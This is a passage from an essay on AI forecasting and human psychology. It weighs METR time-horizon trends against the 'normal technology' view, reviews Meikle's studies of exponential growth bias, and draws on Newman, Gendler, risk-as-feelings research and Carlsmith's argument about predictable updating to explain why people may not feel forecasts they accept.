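Someone can accept all of this and still expect ordinary life to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, made the best-known case for that view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products, and adoption, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect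 AI to follow a similar course, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They also cite survey evidence from 2024 that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

There is good evidence for this argument, which is that the curve, even read correctly, does not measure what it is taken to measure. METR finds similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) notes that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the time horizons inferred from test scores were 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times those Google reports for its own.

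A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by a fairly short time, less than two years at a four-month doubling time and about three years at seven months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, so the delay is lengthening. Reinforcement learning may be the cause. Newsroom America reports that it works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

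Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks people make a simpler mistake and overlook exponential change. His 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* compares commentary on AI with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although case numbers already pointed to one. He says people now notice that AI makes mistakes in programming and conclude that it will never work at a human level, even though it could hardly program at all a few years earlier. He predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Models reached that level months early as measured by the 50% horizon, but at 80% reliability the horizon had only reached three hours by April. The economist Samuel Hammond also thinks people overlook exponential change. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), he wrote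 that the previous twelve months of AI progress would be the slowest for the foreseeable future, and so far the trend in time horizons supports his claim.

Comparing AI progress to an epidemic is reasonable even if that progress eventually levels off, because epidemics follow S-curves too. People who extrapolated in February 2020 were right for practical purposes because the ceiling was still far off. But epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling and roughly what would stop them, while nobody has an equally good account of why AI time horizons double. Schrittwieser's complaint is fair when applied to people who expect next year's models to be about as good as this year's. It doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who could accept every point on METR's chart and still expect hospitals to take decades to adopt AI.

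### When doubt is reasonable

The philosopher Dan Williams has defended responsible scepticism about AI. One mark of responsible scepticism is that it can be proved wrong, because the sceptic names an obstacle, such as the difficulty of training on tasks that no program can score, and says what result would show that it had been overcome. Todd's suspicion that there was a gap between known answers and new insights could be tested in this way, and he gave it up when the results came in. A sceptic who moves to a new obstacle each time one is overcome, without raising her forecasts, repeats the error seen in past forecasts.

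How much a forecaster discounts the trend matters as well as why. A constant risk that growth will stop has little effect on near-term forecasts but greatly lowers distant ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks that in each seven-month period there is a 10% chance that growth will stop for good. The chance that it survives four periods is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so her median forecast for 28 months is still 16 hours, the same as the trend gives. Her median for 56 months is 64 hours, a quarter of what the trend gives.

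To justify betting on 6 hours after calculating 16, a person would have to put the chance of the trend stopping above 20% in every period. Horizons have doubled about sixteen times, from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-6 Astra's work week. If each doubling had carried a 20% risk of being the last, a run that long would have had about a 3% chance of happening. The risk may be higher in future because each step takes more money and electricity, and the past record may understate it because METR's chart would not be famous if the trend had broken early. Even so, she needs a specific reason to think the risk has risen, though she needs much less reason to doubt that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would let her employer do without her.

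## Accepting the growth rate and rejecting the result

People can reject the result of exponential growth because they get the arithmetic wrong or because they don't want to believe it. Nathan Meikle tried to study both causes in *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), his doctoral dissertation in business administration at the University of Utah. It contains six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and participants earned 10 to 30 cents each. The dissertation predates ChatGPT by more than four years, and one of its examples of striking progress is a program that beat four professionals at poker, so the answers are best read as a record of what people believed then.

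In one study, 455 participants guessed what $1 would grow to in 20 and 40 years at one of six yearly rates, without a calculator or scratch paper. At 10%, 61% of them guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50%, 98% guessed too low for 20 years, and everyone did for 40. The typical error for 20 years was 55% of the correct amount at the 10% rate and 99% at the 50% rate. One of Meikle's own examples shows how easy it is to go too low. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) quotes him as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

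### Compounding people's own answers

The dissertation's central study, with 802 participants, did the arithmetic for them. It defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. One group compared humans with computers, and could say that either was a hundred, a thousand or a million times more intelligent than the other. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%. The questionnaire compounded the two answers over 50 years. For someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and chose 50% a year, the calculation was

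1.5⁵⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 638,000.

One group read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years, and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. A second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees. Meikle reasoned that people want to be competent and powerful, so they would mind computers overtaking humans more than computers overtaking chimpanzees. If their wishes affected their beliefs, they would agree less with the statement about humans.

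They did agree less, but only slightly. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in ratings that depended on which species people had read about.

| Participants | Agreement, humans | Agreement, chimpanzees | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 802 | 4.29 | 4.54 | about 1% |
| The 318 who chose 50% a year or more | 4.31 | 4.89 | about 3% |

The 318 participants who chose rapid growth provide the better test, because many of the others never saw computers overtake anyone. At 1% a year, intelligence grows only 1.6-fold in 50 years, so a participant who put humans a hundred times ahead read that humans would still be about sixty times ahead. At 25% it grows about 70,000-fold, enough to close a thousandfold gap but not a millionfold one. At 50% or more, computers end up ahead from any of the available starting points. If the two groups were about equal in size,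 the averages imply that the remaining 484 people agreed to nearly the same extent about humans and chimpanzees, at around 4.3. Almost all of the difference therefore came from the 318, roughly as Meikle had predicted.

Six years later he published a six-page paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024), with Bryan Bonner, who had chaired his dissertation committee. It reports two experiments, and one is very probably the central study. According to the University of Kansas, the paper found that people reject unwelcome implications even when they predict the growth rate themselves, which fits the central study's design and none of the other five. The paper probably also has new material. In the university's sample question, people imagine AIs as intelligent as humans 20 years from now and say how positive they feel about that future, and no study in the dissertation includes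 this question.

### Other reasons to disagree

On average, the human group mildly agreed with the result, scoring above 4, the midpoint of the scale. This was true even of those who chose rapid growth, who had all read that computers would be at least several hundred times more intelligent than humans. They accepted the result a little less readily than the other group did. Meikle told the university that most people don't want AI to be smarter than humans, and so may be "sticking our head in the sand", but these averages are far from a rejection of the result.

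Those who did disagree may have had good reasons. Capability has no unit, so it is hard to say what being 600,000 times better at accomplishing complex goals would mean. Meikle concedes that participants may not have thought of human and computer intelligence as lying on one scale. They could not say so on the questionnaire, nor could they answer that the two were equal or that one was ten times ahead.

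Participants had also said how fast computers improve each year, but had not said that this rate would hold for 50 years. If growth has even a 2% chance each year of stopping for good, it has only a 36% chance of lasting that long. A participant could therefore stand by her growth rate and still bet against the result because she doubts the trend will last, while accepting where it would lead if it did.

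These objections apply to chimpanzees as much as to humans, so they can't easily explain the gap between the groups. But the two cases differ in more than how people feel about them. A participant who thought computers were already ahead of chimpanzees was asked to agree that the lead would grow. One who put humans ahead was asked to agree that the order would reverse, which is a bigger change of mind whether or not she dislikes it. Meikle doesn't report which starting points each group chose, and he didn't measure how much participants disliked either outcome. He writes only that computers surpassing humans is "presumably" the more aversive of the two.

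### Good and bad consequences of the same technology

In a fifth study, which didn't use the comparison with chimpanzees, 639 participants rated their agreement with four forecasts, each with three versions. For example, one group read that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. A second group read that this would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Before rating each forecast, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true. Average agreement across the four forecasts was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the welcome ones and 3.66 for the unwelcome ones.

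This is better evidence that people resist bad news, but it is flawed because the unwelcome versions added a claim to the forecast. Someone who reads "Robots will do most tasks, creating mass unemployment" may believe the first part but expect new kinds of work to replace the old. The welcome versions also added a claim, and people agreed with them at least as much as with the neutral ones, which supports Meikle's view. But some of the unwelcome additions were much stronger claims than the welcome ones. To the forecast that computers will be far more capable than humans in every way by 2080, the welcome version added that they could solve problems such as world hunger, while the unwelcome version added that they would govern humans, which doesn't follow from their being more capable.

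The simplest account of motivated reasoning also predicts that people will agree more with a forecast when they like its consequences. Participants didn't agree more, though the extra claim may have lowered their agreement by about as much as the good news raised it. A cleaner experiment would tell each group about different consequences and then ask everyone to rate the forecast alone.

The sixth study tested whether people resist bad news more when growth is faster. Its 909 participants read that by 2018 computers would either help humans do 50,000 American jobs or replace them in those jobs, and that the number of jobs affected would rise every year by a fixed 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. They then rated a statement that by a certain year computers would either help with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, or replace humans in essentially all jobs and bring poverty. The year in the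 statement was 4516 for the fixed increase, 2101 for 10% growth and 2055 for 50% growth.

Agreement averaged 4.09 for prosperity and 3.48 for poverty. It was also lower for 50% growth (3.63) than for the fixed increase (3.99). Meikle predicted that the gap between prosperity and poverty would widen as growth got faster, but it did not widen significantly. This fits poorly with the central study, where the human and chimpanzee groups differed only among people who had chosen fast growth. Meikle suggests that the sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

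The dates make the effect of the growth rate hard to interpret. Almost anything might happen by the year 4516, so people could find that statement easier to accept without thinking about growth. Participants given a growth rate of 50% a year rated a forecast for 2055, but 50,000 jobs growing at that rate would pass the total of 125 million in 2038.

### What people expected of AI in 2017

If people turn away from forecasts of rapid progress, their own predictions of when AI will arrive should be too late. Meikle found this for particular tasks but not for human-level AI in general. In September 2017, he asked 213 people when computers would be able to do twelve things. He counted four of these as already done, including beating a professional at poker and identifying types of cancer. The median answers were 2020 for poker and 2030 for cancer, and between 5% and 15% of people, depending on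 which of the four they were asked about, said computers would never do it. The median was also 2030 for writing computer programs comparable to human ones, which Meikle thought computers might already have achieved. GPT-6 Astra reached a work-week time horizon in November 2026, which makes that date look late.

Meikle also asked 388 other people about two broader milestones, using questions that researchers had put to AI experts some years earlier. One was a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. The other was a computer that passes a one-hour Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with it and can't tell it is a computer. He predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts, but the public's dates were earlier.

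| Milestone | Probability | Public, 2017 | Experts, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human professions | 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| Most human professions | 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| One-hour Turing test | 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| One-hour Turing test | 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

The experts are a weak standard of comparison because only 21 of them answered the Turing test question, and all answered years before the public did. Experts have since brought their dates forward. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at "every possible task", a harder standard than "most professions", by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

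The public expected self-driving cars to arrive later than experts did, and may turn out to be closer to the truth. Asked when such cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, 100 people gave a median answer of 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely cited AI textbook, told Meikle it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and considered himself more pessimistic than most experts. In 2026, people still drive nearly all of those miles.

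The answers about particular tasks don't fit well with the answers about human-level AI. The typical participant gave even odds of a machine that could do most human professions by 2040, but the median date for a computer organising a fundraiser was 2050, and 41% said "never". Different people answered the two questions, and fundraising might be among the exceptions to "most". Still, this looks like a failure to accept the implications of a forecast, and dislike probably didn't cause it, since few people dread a computer that organises fundraisers. Participants may not consult their general forecast when someone asks about a particular job. The programmer who expects AI to complete month-long projects, but still expects her employer to hire juniors, could be doing the same.

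### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the central study with people who use today's AI. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang review biases that might distort thinking about advanced AI, but they still had to propose experiments to test whether those biases apply to AI as predicted.

The closest recent findings are about what people believe about themselves and those close to them. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that participants thought people they knew well were much less likely to use chatbots to write messages than Americans in general, and treats this as suggestive evidence that people want to think well of their friends. Similarly, in a 2018 Gallup poll that Meikle cites, most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Wishful thinking could produce both results, but so could accurate knowledge.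 If AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs, four-fifths of workers are right to think that theirs will survive. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people barely changed their expectations about jobs after being told in an experiment that human-level AI was near. This doesn't show whether wishful thinking is responsible either, because they may not have believed what they were told.

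In public argument, people accuse both sides of motivated reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreement about AI risk, records the argument that researchers and institutions are in denial because the risks are unsettling. It also records the suggestion that prominent scientists fear AI because they are used to being the cleverest people around and a smarter machine threatens their status. Either may be true of some people, but someone with a motive for a belief can also have good evidence for it.

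A fairer check is whether someone applies the same doubts to welcome and unwelcome forecasts. Suppose the programmer thinks junior jobs are safe because AI struggles with tasks that no program can score. The same weakness should make her less hopeful about AI running clinical trials or improving schools, where success is slow to appear and hard to measure. If she raises it only when a forecast threatens her profession, this is probably motivated reasoning.

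## Why a forecast that is believed may not feel real

A person can accept a forecast, and everything that follows from it, and still live as if she had never heard it. The personal essay *Beware your emotional firewall* describes how its writer understood that certain political upheavals were plausible but could not feel this until they happened. The writer suspects that almost everyone is in the same position with advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a similar gap in his own beliefs about AI. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several causes for such gaps, but mostly to explain other things, such as religious faith, fear of heights or the poor sales of flood insurance.

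### Newman's notional and real assent

The theologian John Henry Newman drew the oldest of these distinctions. In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), he defines assent as accepting a statement without conditions. He calls assent notional when the mind grasps the statement as an abstraction, and real when it grasps a thing through an image left by experience. People who assent notionally are no less sure, but what they accept has less power to move them.

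Newman gives the example of a letter that the Duke of Wellington, Britain's most famous soldier, wrote in the late 1840s to warn about the state of the national defences. According to Newman, nobody questioned the letter and readers could follow its reasoning, yet few felt its truth and nothing came of it. Eleven years later somebody tried to kill the French emperor, French colonels turned their anger on Britain, and the British began forming volunteer forces. Newman thought the colonels had moved Wellington's facts from the intellect to the imagination.

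However, the colonels also showed the public that the French army was angry, which made an invasion more likely than it had been when Wellington wrote. The public may simply have responded to this new evidence. We can't tell from Newman's example which of the two explanations is right, and the same difficulty arises whenever a new AI system shakes someone who had already forecast it.

Newman argued that some numbers are too large for real assent. Anyone can follow the proof that the stars are billions of miles away, but nobody can grasp a billion, so people can accept only that the statement is true. Meikle's participants may have had the same difficulty when they read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. A time horizon may be easier to feel than a ratio of intelligence, because a programmer can picture a work week of software development.

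Newman also described a weaker state, which he called profession, in which people repeat watchwords or memorize arguments without understanding them. His examples of watchwords included "progress." People can repeat "Feel the AGI" in the same way, so someone who predicts that AGI will arrive soon and feels nothing may not believe the forecast herself.

### Gendler's glass walkway

In 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, extending 70 feet from the rim over a drop of thousands of feet. A reporter saw one visitor gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) points out that people who step onto the glass must believe it will hold. They also have what she calls an alief, a bundle of image, feeling and impulse that the surroundings trigger by association. On the walkway, these are the sight of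 the drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

Gendler's experimental evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, who gave people a piece of chocolate fudge and then offered them two more, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. People knew that the ingredients were identical but were strikingly reluctant to eat the second. Gendler argues that they had neither doubted nor forgotten what they knew. If they had doubted it, they would have felt lucky afterwards to have escaped harm. Forgetting doesn't explain the reluctance either, because people hesitate even while they are thinking about what they know.

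In all these cases people feel alarm that they believe to be groundless. The programmer who expects AI to transform her profession has the opposite problem, because she feels calm when she believes she has reason not to. Gendler doesn't discuss such forecasts, but her account extends to them easily. Aliefs respond to surroundings, and the programmer's desk, colleagues and payslip look much as they did last year. If this is why she is calm, a better argument won't disturb her, but a change in what she sees might, even if it taught her nothing new. Gendler's example is setting her watch five minutes fast, which makes her hurry although she knows the real time.

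Miri Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims. Eric Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that to fully believe a statement, a person must live accordingly as well as sincerely endorse it. By that standard, the programmer doesn't fully believe her forecast. This is partly a disagreement about the word "belief", and the terms "stated belief" and "gut-level belief" describe her without settling it. But Schwitzgebel's view is useful for reading surveys, because most people may say that AI will change everything without living as though it will.

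### Feelings that respond to vividness and nearness

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the emotions a person expects to have later, such as regret, from those she has now, while thinking about a risk. Most theories of decision-making had considered only the expected emotions. The paper proposes that present fear depends heavily on how vivid and how close the danger is, and only slightly on its probability, while a careful estimate of the risk depends mostly on probability. When the estimate and the fear conflict, people often act on the fear.

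Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss or electric shock. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 if the chance was 99%. For a painful shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to a mental picture of the shock, which is the same whatever the odds. Similarly, physiological studies had found that while people waited for a possible shock, their arousal rose with its strength but not with its probability, unless the probability was zero.

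Fear also grows as an event approaches. In one study, people who expected a shock in one minute were more anxious than people who expected it in twelve minutes. In another, Ned Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, though the task was no harder than before, and none of the 49 decided to take part.

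Flood insurance provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It sells badly even with heavy subsidies, but people who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it. This remains true after researchers adjust for how likely each person thinks a flood is, so people who see the same risk can still make different decisions about insurance.

A person can even understand a risk without fearing it at all. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well but had occasional losses large enough to make them unprofitable. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a risky deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not, and they often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the injury may have impaired something besides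 fear, and that the patients would have done better than everyone else in a game that rewarded risk.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the programmer will feel little, because "AI will probably transform office work within a decade" is neither vivid nor close. Her feelings would hardly change if she raised her estimate from 20% to 60%, but they would grow stronger as the decade ran out, even if her estimate stayed the same. The theory also predicts too much fear when the picture is vivid. Davies and Roy-Stang make both predictions about AI, using the related idea that people judge risks by whatever comes easily to mind. People may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember one, or overestimate the danger because they have just watched a film about killer robots. Because the theory allows both errors, it is hard to refute unless someone first measures what people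 picture.

The evidence has also weakened since 2001. The paper that reported the shock experiment also reported one in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was only 1% likely, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when the prize was certain. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found that 47% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's work, so the more striking result about shocks remains untested. In experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and coauthors found that reminding people of good or bad experiences had no systematic effect on the risks they took.

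People who learn that a technology is riskier tend to judge it less beneficial, as if a general liking or dislike determined both judgements. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) replicated this related finding in two large studies. The result supports the idea that feelings influence judgements of technology, but it doesn't show that vividness matters more than probability.

### What people learn by sampling

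People also learn about risks from experience, which can have the opposite effect to reading about them. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two groups who faced the same gambles. One group read the probabilities, while the other learned about them by clicking on each option as often as they liked to see its outcomes, before making one choice that counted.

In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes by clicking. The samplers typically clicked only about seven times on each option. The chance of seeing no large loss in seven clicks is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so nearly half of them would have chosen without ever seeing one.

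This result has replicated well. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when sampling error was close to zero.

The programmer knows about future AI progress only from a forecast's description, but her own career has given her a sample of what happens to her profession. Suppose she has worked for twenty years and her profession has not collapsed in that time. Even if the chance of a collapse were 2% each year, she would have a 67% chance of getting through twenty years without one. Her record is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it may feel like strong evidence because it is all she has seen.

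This extension to AI is an inference with two gaps. First, the programmer has both a forecast and a career to learn from, but the 2004 experiment gave nobody both kinds of information. People who only read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight, so the forecast should lead her to give the danger more weight and her career should lead her to give it less. Second, the odds in the experiment never changed, but the programmer thinks her profession will become less secure. If she is right, even a much longer career would have taught her little about the danger.

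### Psychological distance

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, offers another reason why distant events leave people unmoved. According to the theory, people think about things more abstractly as psychological distance grows. They think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. By analogy, "AI will transform the economy" would stay abstract until people had to think about who in their office would still have work on Monday.

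In the original experiment on time, published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 ordinary things either tomorrow or next year. People chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations.

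The effect of psychological distance on abstract thinking has mostly disappeared in larger studies. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) covered 11,775 people recruited through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. A repeat of the experiment on distance in time, with 2,941 of these people, found an effect of 0.08. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were 0.04 and 0.03. Social distance, or how unlike the participant another person was, at first had an effect in the direction opposite to the one predicted, but this vanished after the researchers corrected for how pleasant the descriptions sounded. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a conference in 2025, reported that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate.

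Defenders of the theory object in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants in the large replication were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the language used, and that some translations lost the meaning of the questions. They reanalysed some of the data and ran a new study, and found an effect of temporal distance in both. Even if they are right, an effect that inattention and poor translation can hide is unlikely to explain why whole populations don't feel a forecast.

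The failed replications tested whether remoteness makes people's thinking abstract. They don't count against psychological distance itself, and people may well feel that AGI is remote. The further claim that abstract thinking weakens feelings would need its own evidence.

### Getting used to steady progress

Fast progress can also feel uneventful because people get used to it. In habituation, a response weakens as a stimulus repeats, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Newman observed something similar in people who had read the Gospels since childhood and no longer felt their force. With AI, each release may soon become the standard for judging the next, so nobody experiences the whole change at once.

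The arithmetic of exponential growth makes this plausible. If a doubling is spread over ten releases, each release is a gain of about 7%. Larger steps can also feel alike if people compare each model with the one before. The measured time horizon rose by a factor of 2.2 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 2.4 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. People who judge by ratios would find the two steps about equally impressive, although the first added less than three hours and the second added seven.

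Suppose that a person's idea of normal AI lags L months behind the best system and that the horizon doubles every T months. The best system then always exceeds what she considers normal by the same factor,

2^(L/T).

If her expectations lag a year behind and the horizon doubles every four months, the actual horizon is always 8 times as long as she expects, whether it is an hour or a month. Her surprise therefore stays constant as the horizon grows, and she would feel a difference only if the pace changed.

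The best evidence that expectations reset in this way comes from research on weather. In a 2019 study, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that Americans posted less about unusual temperatures after a few years of repeated exposure. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the previous two to eight years. Yet the tone of their posts showed that extreme temperatures still made them miserable, even after they had stopped finding them remarkable. We can only guess whether AI users reset their expectations at a similar speed, or at all.

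### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts are compatible, and several could be true of the same person, but they imply different ways to make the forecast feel real to the programmer. The entries in this table are inferences, because the theories were not written about AI.

| Account | She watches an AI finish one of her own projects | She then uses it daily for a year | Her forecast moves from ten years away to two |
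|---|---|---|---|
| Alief | Strong effect while she watches | Lasting effect, as her surroundings now include the AI | Little effect |
| Risk as feelings | Strong effect, because it is vivid | Depends on what she pictures | Strong effect |
| Decisions from experience | Small effect, as one case among many | Growing effect | Little effect |
| Construal level theory | Little effect unless the change seems closer | Little further effect | Her picture becomes more concrete |
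| Habituation | Strong effect | Fading effect | Little effect |

The two explanations differ most clearly on the effect of daily use. If people learn to feel the forecast through repeated experience, those who work with AI all day should feel it most. If they get used to AI instead, the feeling should peak soon after they start and then fade, and someone who tries a new model once a year should be more shaken than someone who uses every release. An experimenter could test this by paying some people to use AI in their own work, keeping others away from it, and comparing every few months how often each group mentions AI unprompted when describing their plans. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be less informative, because those who feel the forecast may be more likely to seek AI out.

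In the UC Merced experiment, news that human-level AI was near barely changed people's job expectations. This comes close to testing the last column and counts slightly against the accounts that emphasise nearness, but the experiment measured expectations rather than feelings. The other predictions are apparently untested on AI. Outside AI, the gap between description and experience has the strongest support and construal level theory the weakest. However, the evidence for that gap comes from choices between gambles with fixed odds, which are very different from the situation of a programmer who expects her profession to change.

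## Whether feelings should catch up with forecasts in advance

Theories of vividness, nearness and habit may explain why someone feels little about a forecast, but they don't settle whether she is making a mistake. The programmer could say that calm is pleasant and that she will worry when there is something to see. Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), argues that anyone who can tell that she will worry later usually has a reason to worry now. His essay is about the risk that AI systems with unintended goals will cause an existential catastrophe, but the argument applies to any forecast that someone expects to take more seriously once it starts coming true.

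### Surprised by what he had predicted

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard of the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2013. A few years later, he was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took the argument seriously, but the risk still did not feel real to him. He could picture nuclear war as charred cities and a pandemic as body bags, but he had no picture of an AI catastrophe. When he asked someone in the institute's kitchen for one, they said "whirling knives".

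He expected language models to improve quickly over the next few years and had no particular reason to think the trend would change. Part of him was still surprised when he tried the models that came out around the time of GPT-4. They were about as good as he had predicted, so new information could hardly explain his surprise.

A paper of April 2023 gave Carlsmith a clearer case. It described a simulated town where 25 AI characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith had been thinking about the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which he took seriously as an argument but otherwise tended to forget. The paper made the idea feel more likely. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had not doubted it. If simulated towns are evidence that we live in a simulation, being nearly sure that they would soon exist should already have made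 the idea seem almost as likely. Carlsmith calls catching such moments "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin.

### The limit on future credences

A person's credence in a statement is the probability she gives it. Call her credence today p₀ and her credence after some future piece of evidence p₁. She doesn't know p₁ yet, but if she reasons consistently, today's credence equals the average of the values it might take, weighted by their chances:

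p₀ = E[p₁].

This rule lets her predict the direction of a change. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will tell him. He can be 99% sure that his credence will rise by one point and still follow the rule, because the 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points cancels out the expected rise.

The rule does limit how much she can expect her credence to grow. Let q be the chance she gives to its reaching at least k times today's value. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least q × k × p₀. Since the average has to equal p₀,

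q ≤ 1/k.

Someone at 1% can therefore give at most a 50% chance to reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to reaching 10%.

The chance that her credence ever reaches 10%, even temporarily, is at most one in ten, however long she follows the news. Suppose she stops following it the first time she reaches 10% and keeps that credence for good. Her final credence must still average 1%, which would be impossible if she had more than a one in ten chance of reaching 10%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains the general result with a player who starts the same game over many times. If the odds don't favour him, at most one run in twenty will ever multiply his money by twenty, even if every run goes on for ever.

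The limit is strictest for people with very low credences. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk of catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that credence should think they have at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%, so they can't also think it fairly likely that an impressive new model or a paper in *Nature* would bring them there. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating the risk is good method, and Carlsmith suspects this is the bigger disagreement. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should think they have at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

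### Estimating from a distance

Carlsmith illustrates the mistake he suspects in himself with GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 will probably be frighteningly capable. She guesses in advance that this would make a catastrophe only somewhat more likely, but she would be far more alarmed if she saw such a model in action.

| | Chance | Risk as she judges it from a distance | Risk as she would judge it up close |
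|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is frighteningly capable | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-6 is not | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall | | 18% | 42% |

She says 18% today, but if she trusts the judgement she would make once GPT-6 arrives, she should say 42%. In principle, a trader could profit from the difference. Today she agrees that, if GPT-6 turns out frighteningly capable, she will sell him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She now thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so the deal looks good to her. When the model arrives and is frighteningly capable, she values the ticket at $50, and the trader can sell it back to her at that price. She has lost $20, although nothing she thought unlikely has happened.

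Carlsmith found the same fault in a report he had written in 2021, which put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. It also gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, so the implied risk if it did was only about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would suggest. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

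The programmer can check her plans in the same way. She might ask how large a mortgage she would want if she had just watched an AI finish her last project in an afternoon, and then how likely she is to see that within two years. If she would want a much smaller mortgage and thinks she is quite likely to see this happen, her present plan makes sense to her only as long as she doesn't consider both answers together.

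### When rising worry is consistent

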